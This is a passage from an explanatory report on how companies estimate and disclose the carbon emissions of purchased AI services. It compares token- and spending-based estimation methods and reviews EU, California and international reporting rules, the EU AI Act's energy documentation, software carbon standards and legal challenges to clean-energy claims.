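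The size of the model matters as much as caching. Watershed's defaults are the same for every model size, though the paper recommends using model-specific figures where they exist. For the largest class, the two methods differ by a factor of only 1.7 for the chat and 7 for coding. A customer that doesn't know the model's size and picks the mid-sized class for a model in the largest could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly four.

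These differences matter most for companies that use many coding agents. Llopis-Garcia estimates from Anthropic's published costs that 50 developers could use 216 billion tokens a year, at a cost of about $120,000. On the world-average grid, the methods give:

| Method | Tonnes of CO2e a year |
|---|---|
| Effective tokens, mid-sized model | 2.1 |
| Effective tokens, largest class | 8.3 |
| Money spent, at 0.134 kg per dollar | 16 |
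| Watershed's token defaults, including training | 62 |

Here the spending-based figure is much lower than Watershed's token-based one, the reverse of the $100,000 example. The 62 tonnes is very likely too high, since the formula counts computing that the cache avoids. The 2.1 tonnes could be too low because it assumes efficient servers. A company in this position would do better to report a range and state which model it assumed than to choose one of these figures.

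### Other methods and the companies behind them

In his comparison of published approaches, Llopis-Garcia describes two more methods that appeared in September 2026. Greenpixie measured open models on two generations of Nvidia chips and used statistics to relate energy per token to a model's size and how heavily the servers are used. For closed models, it runs many simulations over a range of possible sizes. Greenpixie's method separates cached from new input and estimates water use.

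The Sustainable AI Group matches each closed model to the five most similar open models it has measured. It uses the closed model's published speed to infer how many requests its servers handle at once. A companion document adds the rest of the server, idle capacity, building overhead, hardware and construction. It also includes all model development in the main footprint, so its results should be higher than those of a method that counts only final training runs.

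Neither group has published energy figures per token, which makes their results hard to check or apply to other workloads. Greenpixie's charts don't show the absolute values, and the Sustainable AI Group gives figures only for whole sessions of typical use.

Most of these methods come from organisations with something to sell. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* has eight authors, six of whom, including lead author John Bistline, work at Watershed. The other two are at Stanford and Tsinghua universities. Trellis reports that Watershed sells carbon-management software and that its clients include Walmart and Dollar Tree. Anthropic, whose models the paper's method would assess, also uses Watershed to measure its own footprint.

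Llopis-Garcia founded SOMA AI, a Barcelona company whose sustainability-reporting software uses his method. He states that his competitors produced the other three methods and that he chose the criteria for comparing them. His objection about PUE is sound, and anyone can check the arithmetic. He thinks his factor for mid-sized models is more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody has tested his factors against the metered electricity use of a commercial AI service. He has proposed a test that would run one open model on metered servers and compare the results with his predictions.

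### Which supplier figures would help most?

Three figures from suppliers would remove most of the guesswork:

- Electricity per million tokens for each model, with separate values for new input, cached input and output. This would replace the guess about model size. Suppliers should also state whether the figure includes building overhead, so that customers do not add it again.
- The regions that served the customer, with the share of its use in each. This would replace a national or world average for the grid.
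- The number of tokens used with each model, including under subscriptions. For message-based estimates, this would remove an uncertainty in the token count that runs from 50% below the central value to 130% above it.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends that suppliers update their figures within two quarters, because models and servers change quickly. For market-based figures, it also recommends that suppliers explain how they divide their clean power among products. Otherwise a supplier could assign most of its clean power to its AI service and report almost no emissions there, without buying any more clean power.

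A supplier's lifetime token total would also narrow the training estimate, but the paper prioritizes electricity data because it is less commercially sensitive.

Suppliers may be reluctant to publish even an average per token, since it could reveal something about their costs. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* argues that disclosure would benefit them because outside estimates are usually too high. Whether it would depends on which method their customers use. If customers rely on Watershed's defaults for coding agents, a supplier could probably lower their reported emissions by publishing its own data. If they use Llopis-Garcia's mid-sized factor instead, the supplier's data might raise their reported emissions.

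## What must be disclosed under law and under standards for AI?

No law requires AI companies to give their customers the electricity figures that would replace this guesswork. Company reporting laws require yearly emissions totals. Separate EU laws on AI models and data centres require energy figures, but most of those go only to public authorities.

### Company reports in the European Union

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive applies to far fewer companies since an amendment called Omnibus I took effect in March 2026. According to Llopis-Garcia, it now covers EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net turnover. These companies must report emissions only if climate change is "material" to them. A company that runs data centres would struggle to argue that it isn't.

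The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what these companies report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), since numbered 2026/1563, replaced the 2023 standards with shorter ones. Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026) reports that the change cut compulsory datapoints by about 60%. The new standards took effect on 10 November 2026 and become compulsory for financial years starting in 2027, so the first reports that must follow them will appear in 2028. For 2026, companies that already report can use the old standards, the new ones, or the old ones with some of the new exemptions, but they must state which they chose.

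The cuts left emissions reporting requirements largely intact. EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), the revised climate standard, requires companies to report Scope 1 emissions, Scope 2 emissions by both the location-based and market-based methods, and every significant category of Scope 3 emissions. Companies can't subtract carbon credits from any of these figures. They must also report their energy use in megawatt-hours, divided into fossil, nuclear and renewable sources, and state which Scope 2 method their climate targets use.

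The standard's default organisational boundary is financial control, but companies may choose operational control or equity share. Whichever they choose, they must show how much of their Scope 1 and 2 emissions comes from the group in their consolidated accounts and how much from elsewhere. In the earlier example of a jointly owned data centre, Company A runs the site but owns only 40% of it, so it would report the 30,000 tonnes of CO2e as emissions from outside its consolidated group. A reader could then see that another company might be reporting them too.

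The most relevant change for AI is a new requirement that companies report, where applicable, emissions from purchased cloud computing and data-centre services as a subset of Scope 3, Category 1. Llopis-Garcia treats this as the legal basis for counting purchased AI, although the standard does not mention AI. The reported figure will combine emissions from model use with those from storage, databases and email, and it is not obvious that a chatbot subscription counts as cloud computing.

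The new line also has no prescribed method for counting electricity emissions, because the requirement to use both location- and market-based methods applies only to Scope 2. The bank in the five-company example buys 1% of a data centre's answers, which adds 300 tonnes for electricity and 16 for hardware. The bank could report as little as 16 tonnes if its supplier has bought enough clean power and passes on a market-based figure, while another bank with the same use and a location-based estimate would report 316 tonnes.

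Many AI companies are based outside the EU. From the 2028 financial year, Omnibus I also covers foreign groups with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU and a large enough subsidiary or branch there. EFRAG's *Exposure Draft ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings* (2026) proposes separate standards for these groups, including one on climate change. The consultation closed on 31 October 2026.

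### California's law after the November ruling

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports under California's Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) were due on 10 November 2026. One day earlier, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge from business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce.

Challengers argued that SB 253 compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). A divided Ninth Circuit panel left the Scope 1 and 2 requirements in place. It considered the required emissions figures factual, tied to a company's own operations and useful to investors, and it credited studies that found mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

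The court held that the Scope 3 requirement is probably unconstitutional. Because the requirement concerns the conduct of other companies, California had to meet a much stricter test, and the court found that it probably could not. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), one reason was that companies would have to collect data from suppliers or rely on industry averages, and neither was accurate enough to justify the burden. Purchased AI illustrates the problem, since the estimates in the previous section ranged from 2.1 to 62 tonnes for the same 50 developers.

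But the court's distinction between a company's own operations and other companies' conduct fits rented computing badly, because the terms of the contract would decide whether California can require disclosure. If an AI developer claims operational control of the servers it rents, the emissions from their electricity fall under its Scope 2 and the state can require the figure. If it buys the same computing as a cloud service, the emissions fall under Scope 3 and, on the court's reasoning, the state probably can't.

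The ruling matters most for developers that rent nearly all their computing, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They could already delay reporting most of their footprint by classing it as Scope 3. If the ruling stands, California may never receive those figures from them. The cloud companies would still report the electricity in their own Scope 2, but combined with the electricity used for all their other customers.

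The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and the lower court still has to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of the law. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down too. WilmerHale said the deadline for requesting a rehearing was around 23 November and that the Supreme Court could also take the case. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that before the ruling, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers the law, had proposed to start with only five Scope 3 categories in 2027.

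SB 253 requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol (Linklaters, *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10*), so they must use both Scope 2 methods. In its comments on CARB's draft template, CRS (2025), the non-profit behind the Green-e certification programme, describes CARB's approach as aligned with the Scope 2 Guidance.

The first reports may be less uniform than that suggests. According to CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), the agency will accept reports prepared for other purposes, with or without an outside review. Companies that had not been collecting emissions data are exempt for the first year, and CARB leaves the choice of emission factors open. The EPA had not published its 2024 power-plant data on its usual schedule, so companies could use the 2023 data, a 2024 dataset generated by another organisation with the EPA's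 code, or any other credible source. A one-year difference can noticeably change a regional factor, as it did in the Harvard preprint.

### IFRS S2 and the missing market-based total

IFRS S2, the international climate standard, is compulsory only in countries that write it into their own rules, and each country decides which companies must use it. It requires companies to report their Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. For electricity, they must report the location-based total and describe any contracts that readers need to know about to understand their Scope 2 emissions, but they don't have to report the market-based total.

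The UK Financial Reporting Council's *TAC Public Meeting November 2025 Paper 8* (2025) explains why IFRS S2 does not require both location- and market-based totals. Many respondents wanted both, but the International Sustainability Standards Board, which wrote the standard, decided that contracts and certificates varied too much between countries. The paper assumes that companies that buy clean power will publish the market-based figure anyway, to show the effect of their purchases. Under IFRS S2, a company could still leave out that figure, which Google and its rivals report most prominently.

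| Rule | Who reports | Scopes | Electricity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive with revised ESRS | EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | 1, 2 and significant categories of 3 | Both |
| California SB 253 | US companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in California | 1 and 2, with 3 likely unconstitutional | Both, through the GHG Protocol, but with wide latitude in 2026 |
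| IFRS S2 | Companies chosen by each adopting country | 1, 2 and 3 | Location-based, with information about contracts |

A stricter GHG Protocol rule on hourly matching would not automatically change the EU or IFRS requirements. Under ESRS E1, companies are to consider the 2015 edition of the Scope 2 Guidance, while IFRS S2 requires the 2004 edition of the Corporate Standard and does not mention the Guidance. Until lawmakers and standard-setters update these references, a company could face different rules under the revised GHG Protocol and in law. Morrison, in *GHGP Advances Carbon Accounting Standards; Releases Scope 2 Feedback*, lists compatibility with existing reporting frameworks among respondents' main concerns about the revision.

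### Energy figures for general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act is the main law that requires an energy figure for an individual model. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used.

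The provider must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but does not have to publish it. Businesses that build products on the model receive separate documents, which the Act does not require to include an energy figure. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the Act classes their model as powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

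These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Llopis-Garcia notes that the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left Article 53, Annex XI and their dates unchanged.

It is unclear whether "energy consumption of the model" includes electricity for answering users. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training and development. The item appears under a heading about the development process, directly after one on training time and computation, and the option to estimate consumption from computing resources suits a finished training run. But he acknowledges that the Act's drafters could have specified training alone, as they did in Annex XIII, which refers to the energy consumption "for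 the training".

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that counts energy for both training and use as part of a model's consumption. Providers report training energy in megawatt-hours. For use, they report only the amount of computation in a benchmark test, because the electricity also depends on the hardware and how the operator runs it.

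Computation alone is a poor proxy for electricity use, because batching can cut the energy per answer several-fold while the computation stays much the same. A regulator with only the benchmark figure would have to guess the electricity use.

The choice of reading can greatly change the documented total. If training a model takes 20,000 megawatt-hours and answering users takes 100,000 a year, a training-only figure would stay at 20,000. A figure that included use would reach 120,000 after one year and 220,000 after two, so it would also need a date. The Commission has the power to specify how providers measure the figure, and using that power would be the simplest way to settle the question.

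To calculate a carbon footprint from even a complete energy figure, an authority would also need to know where the provider trained and ran the model, and whether the figure included cooling.

### What data centres report in the EU

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires reporting by data centre rather than by AI model. It applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 50 of the eight-accelerator servers in the first section. Under a 2024 regulation, their operators report data each year to a European database, including total electricity, electricity for computing equipment, water use and reused heat. The database uses these data to calculate indicators such as PUE.

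Operators also report how much renewable energy they use, with separate figures for guarantees of origin, power purchase agreements and on-site generation. The breakdown helps because readers of company reports often can't tell which kind of purchase explains a low market-based emissions total. But the regulation doesn't require operators to report emissions, and it doesn't distinguish AI from other computing.

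The public sees the database's results only as totals for each country and for the EU. The directive also requires operators to publish information about each site, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) says countries can extend this exemption when they write the directive into national law. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt altogether. Countries can also widen the reporting duty, and Germany sets its threshold by the power of a site's grid connection instead of the power of its computing equipment.

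The 2024 regulation is the first phase of an EU rating scheme for data centres, and the Commission scheduled a wider package on their energy efficiency for 2026. A rating based on PUE would not penalise idle servers. A rating based on renewable energy would depend on how the scheme treated certificates. Operators that signed an industry pact have promised to match all their electricity with clean power by the end of 2030. EUDCA points out that their market-based Scope 2 emissions from purchased power would then be zero. Those operators would all get the same rating under a market-based scheme, even if one ran on a coal-heavy grid.

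### Technical standards for software and AI

A company that wants a figure for one AI system, rather than for the whole business, can choose between several voluntary standards. The simplest is Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), which the Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed and ISO published as ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024. It produces a rate:

SCI = (electricity × grid emission factor + share of hardware emissions) ÷ number of units

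The unit can be anything whose number grows with use, such as users, requests or tokens. The standard requires a location-based emission factor and gives no credit for certificates or offsets. A company can therefore improve its score only by using less electricity or hardware for each unit, or by running the software on a cleaner grid.

The Foundation's version for AI divides the score in two. One score covers development, including data preparation and training, and belongs to the company that provides the model. The other covers running the finished model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* similarly recommends keeping training on a separate line.

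ITU-T L.1410, from the UN's telecommunications agency, applies life-cycle assessment to digital equipment, networks and services. The GHG Protocol's 2017 ICT sector guidance takes a similar approach, based on its Product Standard, and has a chapter on cloud and data-centre services. The basic design of both predates the current wave of AI products, so neither gives a default for choices such as how many answers a training run's emissions should be divided among.

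ISO/IEC TR 20226 is specific to AI, but it contains no requirements, so a company can't meaningfully claim to comply with it. The technical report describes environmental aspects of AI systems and possible ways to measure them.

| Standard | Boundary | Unit | Certificates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI (ISO/IEC 21031) | Running the software, plus a share of hardware manufacture | Chosen by the user | Not counted | Voluntary international standard |
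| SCI for AI | Separate scores for developing and running a model | Depends on the score, for example a token | Not counted | Voluntary industry specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Discusses the whole life cycle | None required | No rule | Informative report |
| ITU-T L.1410 | Raw materials to disposal | Defined for each study | Depends on the electricity mix chosen for the study | Voluntary recommendation |
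| GHG Protocol ICT guidance | Life cycle of a digital product or service | Defined for each study | A supplier's factor counts if the regional average excludes that power | Voluntary guidance |

The data centre from the earlier examples shows how far apart the results can be. It uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that averages 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and produces 100 billion answers. Its accelerators account for 1,600 tonnes a year. Suppose that training the model emitted 10,000 tonnes, that the model will serve for two years, and that the operator buys all its electricity from a supplier that sells only wind power. Leaving out fuel supply, networks, users' devices and disposal, the results in grams of CO2e per answer are:

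| Calculation | Electricity | Hardware | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI for AI, running the model | 0.30 | 0.016 | Separate score | 0.316 |
| Life-cycle assessment with the grid average | 0.30 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.366 |
| ICT guidance with the wind supplier's factor | 0 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.066 |

The SCI figure is nearly five times the figure in the last row, even though it excludes training. An operator could report either and truthfully cite a recognised method. If the regional average still included the supplier's wind power, the ICT guidance would require the grid average instead, and the total would return to 0.366 grams.

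The choice of unit can also hide a rise in emissions per answer. If the model starts to reason at length and writes four times as many tokens per answer, with the same energy per token, its score per token stays the same while its score per answer roughly quadruples. Two SCI scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit and boundary.

### Legal challenges to clean-energy claims

Companies can also face legal action over voluntary claims. In September 2025, a group of Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They argued that the companies could be misleading consumers by using unbundled certificates to present themselves as running on clean power while their data centres drew fossil-fuel power from the grid. The letters requested information, but attorneys general can also sue under state consumer-protection laws.

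The attorneys general's criticism resembles that of climate groups that want stricter Scope 2 rules. But the attorneys general also worried about electricity prices and grid reliability, so the two groups would probably disagree about the remedy.

Following the GHG Protocol would help a company defend its emissions total, but not necessarily an advertisement based on that total. The US Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, which explain how the agency judges environmental marketing, allow a company to support a renewable-energy claim by matching its conventional electricity use with certificates. However, they are guidance and leave room for dispute about what customers understand. An auditor can check the claim "We bought renewable energy equal to our yearly electricity use", but "Our AI runs on renewable energy" suggests that the physical supply is renewable, which yearly certificates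 can't establish.

California argued that SB 253 would help prevent misleading climate claims. According to Morrison Foerster, the Ninth Circuit found no evidence in the record that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people. That finding concerned the justification for a law covering thousands of companies, and it doesn't protect any particular claim.

European law is stricter about offsets. In August 2025, a Frankfurt court stopped Apple from advertising a watch in Germany as "CO2-neutral", because the leases on most of the land in the forestry project behind the claim would expire in 2029. An EU directive that member states were due to apply from 27 September 2026 goes further and bans claims that a product has a neutral or reduced climate impact because of offsets. An AI company that advertised "carbon-neutral answers" based on carbon credits would fall under the ban.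 Energy certificates are not offsets, so claims based on them remain subject to the general rules against misleading consumers.

### How much of this reaches the public

Mandatory disclosure is most informative about companies that own their equipment. Once the first-year exemptions end, SB 253 should require SpaceX to report emissions from any Memphis gas turbines it controls. EU reports will let readers compare location-based and market-based totals without searching an appendix. The new cloud line will give a first indication of how much computing ordinary businesses buy.

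A reader still can't use these reports to find the emissions of a model, an answer or, in most cases, a single data centre. A developer that rents its servers can report almost no emissions in California, and its customers will base their reported cloud emissions on estimates that may differ tenfold.

Some of the missing figures will exist in government files. The AI Office can request a model's energy consumption, and the European database holds the electricity use of individual data centres. Neither law requires the authorities to link the two figures, and the public cannot see either.
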